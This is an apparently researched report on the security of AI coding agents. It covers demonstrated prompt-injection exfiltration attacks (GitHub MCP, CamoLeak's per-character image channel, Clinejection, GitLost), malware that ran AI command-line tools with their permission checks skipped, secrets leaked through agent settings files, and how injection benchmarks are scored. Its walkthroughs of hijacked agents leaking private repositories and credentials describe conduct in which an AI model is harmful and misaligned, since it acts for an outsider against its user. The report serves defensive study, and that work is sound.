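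Static analysis works best when the user already knows which weakness to look for. Jenko and colleagues chose CodeQL's rules to match the weakness they were trying to cause, and 98% of the reports they checked by hand were correct. A company that scans its own code doesn't have this advantage. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%, so CodeQL missed about three quarters of the cases.

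The weaknesses that XOXO causes are probably among the harder ones to detect, because the assistant usually omits a check rather than adding anything suspicious. In one case, a renamed function led GPT-4.1 to leave out a check for line breaks in text that it placed in a web response. The code worked and looked reasonable. A scanner that searches for dangerous patterns may find nothing, and a human reviewer has to notice that a check is missing.

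Unit 42 calls the developer "the ultimate safeguard" and advises reading all suggested code before running it. This is sound advice, but people may not be good at following it. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a user study by Perry and colleagues, with no attacker involved, in which participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Reviewing the project's history may not help either, because an XOXO attacker contributes only a harmless renaming and the INSEC comment is never saved in the project.

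Having the agent review its own code seems more promising. Sun and colleagues asked agents to review insecure code just after writing it, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In those cases, they could evidently recognize the weakness but had copied it anyway. But the study tested this review only on vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how often the same review would raise false alarms on secure code.

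## How assistants leak secrets and source code

A coding assistant can leak private data from the developer's workspace, such as keys and source code, usually because an outsider tricks the agent into sending it somewhere. It can also reveal its system prompt to users if the model doesn't recognise that they are asking for its instructions. Secrets that the model memorised during training, such as passwords, can appear in ordinary answers to anyone who uses it.

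### The assistant's own instructions

Xie and colleagues extract the system prompt with a tool that requests it as one of its inputs. Anyone can use this method on their own computer with their own copy of the product.

A leaked system prompt does little direct harm. A vendor gives all its customers much the same prompt, so it contains nothing private about any of them unless a company has added a password or internal details of its own. A leaked prompt mainly helps attackers carry out other attacks, such as QueryIPI's poisoned tool descriptions.

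### Three conditions for stealing workspace data

An attacker needs more than a successful injection to steal data from a workspace. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together make theft possible:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It can send information to a place the attacker can read.

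Many coding agents meet all three conditions in normal use, since they read the developer's files, look things up on the web and run commands that can connect to the network. In the AIShellJack tests, exfiltration payloads succeeded in just over half of runs. The outward channel is the hardest condition to keep track of. Willison points out that data can leave through any web request, including one that only loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks.

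*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, shows how the conditions combine. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with a user's repositories. The user had one public repository and several private ones, and the agent was Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop app. Invariant Labs posted an issue with planted instructions in the public repository, and the user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

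Removing any one of the conditions would have stopped this leak:

| Condition | How the agent met it | A change that would have stopped the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It could open all the user's repositories | Give it access to the public repository only |
| Untrusted text | It read issues, which anyone can post | Show it only issues from project members |
| Outward channel | It could create public pull requests | Let it read repositories but not write to them |

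With the first change, the agent might still have followed the instruction in the issue but would have found nothing private. With the second, it would never have received the instruction. With the third, the private information would have reached only the user's chat, assuming the agent had no other tool that could send it out.

Each change also removes something people want from an agent. An agent that ignores strangers' issues can't help with most bug reports on a popular project. Human approval is a weaker alternative. The desktop app asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

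Invariant Labs proposes a compromise that limits the agent to one repository per session, so an agent that has read public issues can't then open a private project. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack. It would be less effective if the agent also had a web browser, because text planted in a private repository could still make the agent send that repository's contents elsewhere.

Invariant Labs says GitHub can't fix the problem by patching the server, because the server's code has no flaw and the agent combined legitimate actions in a harmful way. GitHub could presumably build the one-repository limit into the server, since every request passes through it. But the server can't distinguish a user's request to open a private project from one that originated with the issue. Invariant Labs, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, demonstrated this one on a single account and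 gives no success rate.

### CamoLeak and the image channel

A second demonstration, Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, targeted GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website. In June 2025 a researcher at the company hid instructions in a pull request's description, using a comment that GitHub doesn't display on the page. When a different user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot read the comment and followed the instructions. Copilot has the same permissions as the person using it, so the instructions could direct it to that person's private repositories.

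Getting the data to the attacker was harder. Copilot could encode private text in a link, but the victim would have to click it. A browser loads images without a click, but GitHub's website blocks images from outside addresses unless they pass through GitHub's relay server, Camo. Camo accepts only image addresses that GitHub has signed in advance, so an attacker can't have Copilot create a new one that contains stolen data.

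The researcher got round this by obtaining a signed address for each letter and symbol beforehand. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a series of invisible images, and the researcher's server could reconstruct it from the order of the requests. The researcher used this method to obtain the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project and the results of a search for Amazon cloud keys in the victim's code. Because every character needs its own image, the method is better suited to a 40-character key than to a large codebase.

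GitHub had fixed the vulnerability by 14 August 2025. It turned off all images in Copilot Chat, which closed the automatic channel but wouldn't by itself stop Copilot from following hidden comments. The researcher had also got Copilot to recommend a malicious package, an attack that doesn't need images.

Willison observes that vendors usually fix data leaks this way, by closing the channel. That makes sense, because a vendor can turn off images but can't reliably make a model ignore planted instructions. But the fix protects only the vendor's own product, and a developer who combines tools from several publishers may open a new channel that none of those publishers controls.

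### Agents in build pipelines

Software projects often run automated jobs when somebody changes the code or opens an issue. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, and its jobs test, package and publish software. Some of these jobs now include a coding agent that sorts new issues or reviews proposed changes.

Agents that run in build pipelines are unusually exposed because outsiders can submit text that the agents read, the jobs often have access to valuable credentials, and nobody is present to reject a suspicious command. An attacker who plants text in a project normally has to wait until a developer's agent reads it. In a build pipeline, opening an issue may be enough to start the agent, and the attacker can open another if the first attempt fails.

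Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations, added an automated job on 21 December 2025 in which Claude read and responded to each new GitHub issue. Claude could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the job. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in an issue's title could get Claude to install a package containing an attacker's code. When he tested this step in a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time.

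The job had little worth stealing apart from a key to Anthropic's service. But it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could put tampered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them and steal its publishing tokens. The attacker could also use those tokens to publish the versions that ordinary users install.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the job within 30 minutes.

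The attack described so far was a demonstration, but a real theft had probably already taken place. On 17 February, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Rizwan (2026) explains in Cline's *Post-mortem* that the company had tried to revoke its tokens on 9 February but deleted the wrong one. The unauthorised version was the latest release for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' computers without their consent. Rizwan says Cline's own code was unchanged and the attacker took no user data. The damage was therefore slight, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

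It is less certain that the thief obtained the token through prompt injection. Rizwan presents the issue-sorting job as the start of the incident but describes only what an attacker could have done with it. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

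Researchers have since demonstrated similar attacks on agents from larger companies. SecurityWeek describes Comment and Control, a set of attacks from April 2026 that use GitHub titles and comments to hijack pipeline agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. A malicious pull request title got Anthropic's security review agent to run commands, extract credentials and publish them as a security finding or in the job's log. Restricting which network addresses the agent could reach would not have prevented this, because it leaked the credentials through the report it was supposed to write. Google's agent revealed a full API key, which lets its holder use a paid service at the owner's expense.

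In *GitLost*, Levi, a researcher at Noma Security, demonstrated another leak in July 2026, this time in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams write an agent's pipeline instructions in plain English. The agent in the test could read an organisation's private repositories and post public comments. Levi wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but a small change in wording bypassed them.

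Levi exaggerates slightly in saying that an attacker needs no access or credentials, since opening an issue requires a GitHub account. More importantly, the attack works only if the organisation has given the agent access to its private repositories. Invariant Labs had demonstrated almost the same combination over a year earlier, but this time there was no user who could refuse a tool call.

### Thefts that did not depend on a hijacked agent

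Attackers can also steal secrets from a build pipeline without fooling a model. In August 2025, an attacker compromised Nx, a set of software-building tools installed about six million times a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, the attacker opened a pull request with shell commands in its title, and a job that checked titles ran the commands by mistake. The attacker used the resulting access to steal Nx's npm publishing token.

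In both the Nx and Cline cases, a stranger's title could lead to commands running in the pipeline. Programmers can fix Nx's flaw by making the job treat the title as plain text, but this doesn't work for an agent that has to read the title and decide what to do about it. Rizwan calls giving a model shell access in such a job "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

AI played a part only later in the Nx attack. The attacker published malicious versions of the packages, which were available for four hours and collected secrets from the computers that installed them. The malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and ran them with settings meant to skip their permission checks and a prompt to list files that might contain secrets. Like the Amazon Q extension incident, this was not prompt injection.

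*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the malware published over 1,700 users' secrets on GitHub, including more than 2,000 verified secrets. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

The malware did most of its damage with ordinary code that copied tokens from known places, and the AI assistants contributed little. About half of the victims had an assistant installed. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions, and many searches by all three assistants covered only Nx's own folder. The assistants helped steal data in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files taken in Wiz's sample contained fewer than 100 unique working secrets.

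One version of the malware's prompt told the assistant that it was carrying out an authorised penetration test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. The GTG-1002 operators succeeded with a similar claim around the same time, perhaps because they also split up their attacks.

Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the published secrets, and most kept working until GitHub revoked them in bulk. Nx and Cline have stopped using permanent npm tokens. Their pipelines now authenticate to npm for each release, so there is no lasting token to steal. An attacker who took over the release job could still publish malware, so Nx also requires a person to approve every release.

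A larger theft began on 10 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen GitHub credentials to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. In more than 1,800 of them, the attacker's script ran and sent back pipeline secrets and cloud credentials. It also searched for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot tokens. The attacker is known to have entered these projects with the stolen credentials, and there is no sign that an AI agent was hijacked. Replacing the stolen keys may not shut the attacker out, because the script could also change cloud account settings to allow later access.

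### Secrets published by accident and memorised in training

Some leaks happen without an attacker. If a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code asks to run a command, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. It also sets Git, the program that tracks changes to the project, to ignore this file. But that setting applies only on the developer's computer and has no effect if somebody has already added the file to the project.

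Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file. They contained 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, or about 2% of the repositories that had such a file. The secrets included a database vendor's administrator key and the owner password for a database of medical records. Apiiro also examined 1,105 repositories with exposed real secrets. In 539 of them, Claude had co-authored the commit, or saved change, that altered the file.

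Security scanners often miss these leaks because they search for strings formatted like keys, and a password in a command can be an ordinary word. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

A model can memorise a secret when public files like these end up in its training data. Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, especially passages that appeared many times. Someone who asks a model to complete a line of code that sets a password may therefore get a real one, without any access to the owner's computer. For public code, this adds little to what the same person could find by searching GitHub, unless the owner has since deleted the file.

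It is hard to measure how many working secrets a model has memorised, because models also generate realistic-looking fake keys, and often the only sure way to tell whether a key works is to try it on somebody else's account. The owner of a leaked password doesn't need to know whether a model has memorised it, since changing the password makes every copy useless.

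## Measuring resistance to prompt injection

To measure how well a model resists prompt injection, testers have to decide what the attacker can write, what the model can do and what counts as a successful attack. These decisions can affect the result as much as the choice of model does.

### Tests that check what the model writes

Bhatt and colleagues added an injection test to CyberSecEval in April 2024. Each test case has three parts: a system prompt that sets a rule, a hostile input meant to get around the rule, and a yes-or-no question for a judge model. In the simplest case, the system prompt contains a secret word and an instruction not to reveal it. The input is a request for the word, and the judge checks whether the response contains it. This check leaves less room for error than the cyberattack helpfulness test, where the judge has to decide whether an answer would be useful to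 an attacker.

The hostile inputs use 15 techniques. Some are written as if by a system administrator, some switch to another language, and some hide the request in a long text. Asking for the forbidden content in a different format, such as a translation, worked in most cases, while disguising it in a code such as Morse rarely did. Bhatt and colleagues left out attacks that take several messages and attacks that a program refines automatically, so a determined attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

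The test cases include direct and indirect injection. They are divided into rule-breaking that causes no evident harm, such as getting a literature chatbot to give medical advice, and rule-breaking that does, such as revealing private data. A developer might tolerate some of the first kind but none of the second. The sorting is sometimes odd. The harmful group includes a CV with a planted instruction that makes the model admit to the candidate that an AI wrote the email they are reading.

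According to the paper's abstract, between 26% and 41% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. The version Bhatt and colleagues published on Meta's website gives 25% to 50%, although both abstracts carry the same date. The body of the paper matches neither version, giving 17.1% as the lowest average in one place and 13% to 47% as the range in another. The 13% to 47% range is probably a copying error, because the introduction gives the same numbers for a separate test of whether models will misuse a code interpreter. All these figures are for models from early 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

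The format also has limits as a test of coding agents. In the paper's printed examples of indirect injection, the outsider's text is part of the user's message. A coding agent would normally receive it as a file or tool result, with tags marking it as such, so the test lacks a cue that developers train models to use. The model also has no tools, so when the planted text in one case is an instruction to email employee records to an outsider, the judge can only check whether the records appear in the answer.

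### Tests that check what the agent does

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave the model tools and checked what it did with them. The agent works in one of four simulated environments, where it can read and send emails, make payments or book hotels. The user gives it an ordinary task, and text that it reads along the way contains an instruction from the attacker. Within each environment, the researchers combined every user task with every attacker's goal:

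| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A program then checks the state of the environment, such as whether money has reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a judge model because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

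AgentDojo reports three rates. The first is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. The second is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The third, the attack success rate, is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. All three are necessary because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

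Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against the best agents less than 25% of the time. Against GPT-4o, the model they used for most of their experiments, the rate was 47.7% when the injected message correctly named both the user and the model. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. Using the most effective of four phrasings for each task, instead of one phrasing throughout, added another 10 points. A real attacker could easily make these small changes, so a score from a single fixed phrasing is weak evidence of how an agent would do against someone who tries several.

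More capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it. Similarly, one attack had a 0% success rate because it required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email the user's personal details to the attacker, and the agent often did only one. This counted as a failed attack, although the user would still have lost either money or privacy.

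AgentDojo's original version has no coding tasks. It has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), but still uses the same four environments. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes GitHub tasks, longer workflows and helpful instructions from third parties. These instructions matter for coding because an agent that ignored all outside instructions would be safe from injection but couldn't follow a project's guide to building its software.

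### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan tested coding agents in a public competition, with support from several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks against 13 models. In 15 of the 41 scenarios, the agent was working in a software repository and the attacker controlled text such as a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew which harmful action they had to cause.

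In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a judge model confirmed that the agent's final reply concealed this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Coding scenarios had the lowest success rate, 2.51%, compared with 4.82% for other tool use.

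The concealment rule makes the models look safer than they were. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

For Opus 4.5, the share concealed was 23.7%. Dividing 0.5% by 23.7% suggests that the model took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts and usually revealed the attack in its reply. This would alert the user but wouldn't undo the theft of a password.

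The choice of denominator matters even more. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts, which gives 3.2%, whereas dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%.

The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. Attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark consisting mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look more resistant than it is. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that most of the attacks in their benchmark came from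 tests on weaker models.

### What developers report

Anthropic used to report results on an older Gray Swan benchmark, but stopped when Claude models scored so well that it could no longer tell them apart. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic uses a successor with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

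| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude. But the 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 comes from attacks that date from early 2026, before the model existed, and that nobody had tuned to it.

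OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate isn't directly comparable to Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, and its figure for Sol is 7 points higher than Anthropic's. Relative to Sol's rate in the same evaluation, Opus 5's rate was a tenth and Astra's was just under a third. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but the comparison is rough, and OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

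OpenAI also tested Astra with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. The share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. The comparison is loose because the two measures differ. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra is probably better at resisting GPT-Red's attacks than injections in general. Resistance to direct injection was even higher, at 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which resisted attacks in the chat better than attacks through tools and outside content.

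### Attackers that adapt

Fixed attacks become outdated as developers train against them. Anthropic uses several tests that try to approximate adaptive attacks, which are tuned against the particular defence they face. For coding, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures and makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic runs the test with and without probes, classifiers that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

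| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |

These results are for models with extended thinking, which reason at length before answering. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.8 did much worse, failing at least once in 38 scenarios. In the Mythos 5 row, the attacker broke three more scenarios with the added safeguard than without it. This difference is probably due to chance, since a safeguard is unlikely to help an attacker, and it gives a rough idea of how much chance affects the results.

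The coding test is only partly adaptive. Shade learned to attack these 40 scenarios by training against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on the new ones. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might have broken more than 13 scenarios. In the test where agents operate a computer through its screen, the attacker optimises directly against the test cases.

In results from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that no attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

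Those last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in the Opus 5 card's version of this test. If Opus 4.6 was also tested on 14, the safeguards made a difference in only three. With so few scenarios, a result of 11 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 95%.

Shade is designed to keep improving, so Opus 4.8 may have faced a stronger attacker than the older Opus 4.6 did. The difference between the 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding and the 23 scenarios in which Opus 4.8 failed is therefore not enough to show that Anthropic's models got much worse, though some of the decline may be real.

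### Why repeated attempts are not independent

Developers often report success rates for several numbers of attempts, since a real attacker may be able to try again. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Claude Opus 4.5, the system card used Anthropic's earlier choice of benchmark, Gray Swan's test of general tool use. The news site The Decoder gives the results, which the table compares with the formula for *p* = 4.7%:

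| Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is close at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, because the 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. Attackers soon succeed against the easy targets. After that, only successes against the hard targets add to the count, and each attempt on those has a much lower chance of success.

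A simple model with two kinds of target reproduces the figures. Suppose that attacks never work on 37% of the targets and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working on the other 63%. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 0.075, or 4.7%. Within 10 attempts the attacker succeeds against 34% of all targets, and within 100 against 63%. The real targets probably vary more gradually, and the good fit doesn't prove that 37% of them are immune.

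Opus 5's results in Anthropic's browser test have the same pattern. The attacker made 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and 3.70% of the attempts succeeded, or about 48. If these successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only 11. When one attempt succeeded in a scenario, others tended to succeed there too.

A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. The single-attempt rate of 4.7% is far below the 63% success rate over repeated attempts, which the independence formula overstates. The success rate also levels off partly because the attacker has a limited stock of ideas. In the Gray Swan competition, participants found one template that, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time people discovered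 templates like this. A target that has resisted 100 variations of old attacks may still be vulnerable to the first new one.

### What a zero can hide

When Anthropic repeated the browser test on Opus 5 with auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the problem might be solved, at least for browser agents.

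The true failure rate can be above zero even when a test finds no failures. If attackers could break a share *p* of all such scenarios, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 of them would be (1 − *p*)^129. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%, so 2.3% is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation.) The test therefore rules out a rate of 10% but not one of 2%.

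Successes cluster within scenarios, so ten attempts in one scenario provide much less information than one attempt in each of ten scenarios. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would therefore make the upper bound too low, at 0.23%. The same problem affects the February result for Opus 4.6, whose 200 failed attempts would leave an upper bound of 1.5% even if they had been fully independent.

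The bound also covers only scenarios and attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic selected the 129 environments, and they are not a random sample of what a browser agent will encounter. Attackers who studied auto mode and designed attacks around it could succeed more often, and no formula can account for that.

The headline figure of zero also overstates the model's own resistance. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed in 71 of the 129 scenarios and Opus 4.8 failed in 81. With auto mode, which checks both what the agent reads and what it tries to do, Mythos 5 failed in none and Opus 4.8 failed in one. The zero is therefore mainly evidence about auto mode. A company that used Opus 5 through its own software without equivalent checks should expect a result closer to the 11 scenarios out of 129 in which Opus 5 failed without safeguards.

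### Why the figures cannot be ranked against academic rates

Liu and colleagues' AIShellJack study reported attack success rates of 41% to 84% for Cursor and Copilot, and Anthropic reports 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding. These results do not establish that Opus 5 is about a hundred times safer than those products.

The unit of counting alone can produce differences of this size. Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5, but it broke 13 of 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. Both are correct attack success rates for the same test, though the second is 58 times the first. Liu and colleagues' rates are the share of single runs that succeeded, including partial successes.

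Attacker effort also differs. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario and had practised on them beforehand, while Liu and colleagues ran each payload once and always used the same framing. The academic attack was weaker in this respect, so the gap in resistance could be larger than the figures suggest. Most of the other differences make the figures overstate the gap.

One difference is the agents' permissions, since Liu and colleagues let the agents run any command without approval. Another is that they tested complete commercial editors, including anything the vendors had added to the prompt, whereas Anthropic mostly tests its newest model in environments built for testing. Xie and colleagues' tests of poisoned tool descriptions showed that moving from a simulated agent to a real product can change the result greatly.

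Even results for one model vary widely. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already worked on some model, and 4.7% on the benchmark in its system card. The competition figure includes all the failed attempts by participants who were still learning.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 faced the same scenarios and the same attacker, so the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% is good evidence of improvement, at least against Shade.

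None of these rates measures how often attacks succeed in practice. Anthropic describes its test conditions as deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That is true of an attack on one developer's laptop, but less so of an attack on a public project's build pipeline, where the attacker can read the configuration and keep opening new issues. An attacker can also put one payload on a popular web page and wait for thousands of agents to read it. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% on the Gray Swan benchmark, about 20 attacks would succeed if the page were read 10,000 times.

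## What compliance tests and injection tests tell about each other

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports two tests of the model as a coding agent. In the first, a user asks for something like malware, and the model should refuse. In the second, a user asks for ordinary programming work, but text planted by an outsider contains a different request, and the model should carry on with the user's work. Opus 5 refused 89% of the malicious requests, and 0.56% of the injection attempts succeeded.

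Compliance tests and injection tests measure different kinds of safety. A compliance test measures whether a model recognises requests it should refuse no matter who makes them, while an injection test measures whether it acts only for the person entitled to instruct it. Anthropic now separates the two by who the attacker is. It used to report both direct and indirect injection on one of its benchmarks, but dropped direct injection because the attacker in that case is the user.

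### One command in both tests

Environment variables are settings that an operating system passes to the programs it starts. On a developer's machine they often include database passwords and keys to cloud services. One short command lists them all. Intruders run it to find out what else they can reach, so it is among the MITRE ATT&CK discovery techniques that Liu and colleagues turned into payloads.

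Suppose a developer's program can't connect to its database, and the developer asks the agent to list the environment variables. The agent should do it, because the developer could have run the command themselves. Declining because the command looks like reconnaissance would be a false refusal.

Now suppose the developer asks the agent to tidy up some code, and a rule file copied from the internet contains an instruction to list the variables first and save them to a file. The command and its output are the same as before, but an agent that runs it has failed because the developer didn't ask for it. This is true even though the list harms nobody unless somebody sends it off the developer's disk. A compliance test can't detect this failure. If it included the command at all, it would probably be as a harmless request that the model should grant.

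Such an ordinary command also complicates injection tests, because an agent might list the variables for a legitimate reason, which would look like a successful attack. As with insecure code, testers have to subtract the rate at which the agent does this without an attack, which they can measure by repeating the task with a clean rule file. This matters less for a payload that adds a login key, which an agent would hardly ever do by itself.

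### Different victims and different mistakes

The table compares the two kinds of test, along with an interpreter-abuse test from CyberSecEval 2 that lies between them.

| | Compliance test | Interpreter-abuse test | Injection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the request | The user | The user | An outsider, through content the model reads |
| Who would suffer | Mostly third parties | The owner of the computer that runs the code, or third parties | The user and the user's employer |
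| Correct response | Refuse | Refuse | Ignore the request and finish the user's task |
| What counts as a failure | Useful help with the request | Code that a judge model considers compliant | Doing what the attacker wanted |
| Cost of over-caution | Security staff can't get legitimate help | The same, and administrators can't get some system code | The agent ignores useful project instructions or abandons the task |

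An agent should refuse the request in a compliance test, but in an injection test it should ignore the injected instruction and continue the user's task. If it stopped work whenever it found a suspicious instruction, any outsider could halt a project by posting one. This is why AgentDojo also measures whether the agent completes the user's task while under attack.

The tests also differ in how a model should treat context. In a compliance test, it should consider the user's explanation, because some security work is legitimate only in the right circumstances, although it can give the explanation too much weight. Anthropic's reviewers found Claude Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate, such as an academic exercise. In an injection test, the model should give no weight to an explanation in the injected text, however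 good it is, because its writer has no authority over the agent.

Developers measure over-caution much better in compliance tests than in injection tests. Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 report both the refusal rate for malicious coding requests and the success rate for legitimate ones. Their injection results for coding give only the attacker's success rate, so a model that treated every file in a project as suspicious would score very well. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its new safeguards for browser agents raised 15 times fewer false alarms than the old ones, but it didn't give the number of false alarms.

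### Asking a model to attack its own interpreter

By 2024, some chat assistants could run the code they wrote in an attached interpreter. Bhatt and colleagues tested whether a user could get a model to misuse one. They wrote 500 prompts, 100 in each of five categories:

- Container escape, or breaking out of the isolated environment in which the code runs.
- Privilege escalation on the host computer.
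- Post-exploitation, for example keeping a malicious process running after a restart.
- Reflected attacks, which use the interpreter to attack other systems.
- Social engineering, such as sending deceptive emails from the interpreter.

Models complied with between 13% and 47% of the requests, averaging 35%. A judge model read each answer and decided whether the code complied with the request, but the code was never run. Bhatt and colleagues explain that this avoids the danger of running live attack code, costs less and makes the test easier for others to use. However, code that could not escape a container counts the same as code that would, so the 35% measures the models' willingness to comply and is only weak evidence of the damage they could do.

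In practice this is a compliance test with a different victim. One sample prompt is for a script to attack an organisation's web applications, and another is for a phishing script. Both would fit the cyberattack helpfulness test without their opening sentence, which mentions a code interpreter. The others are closer to injection payloads, since they concern things like gaining administrator rights or scheduling a hidden task, which an outsider might well plant in a rule file.

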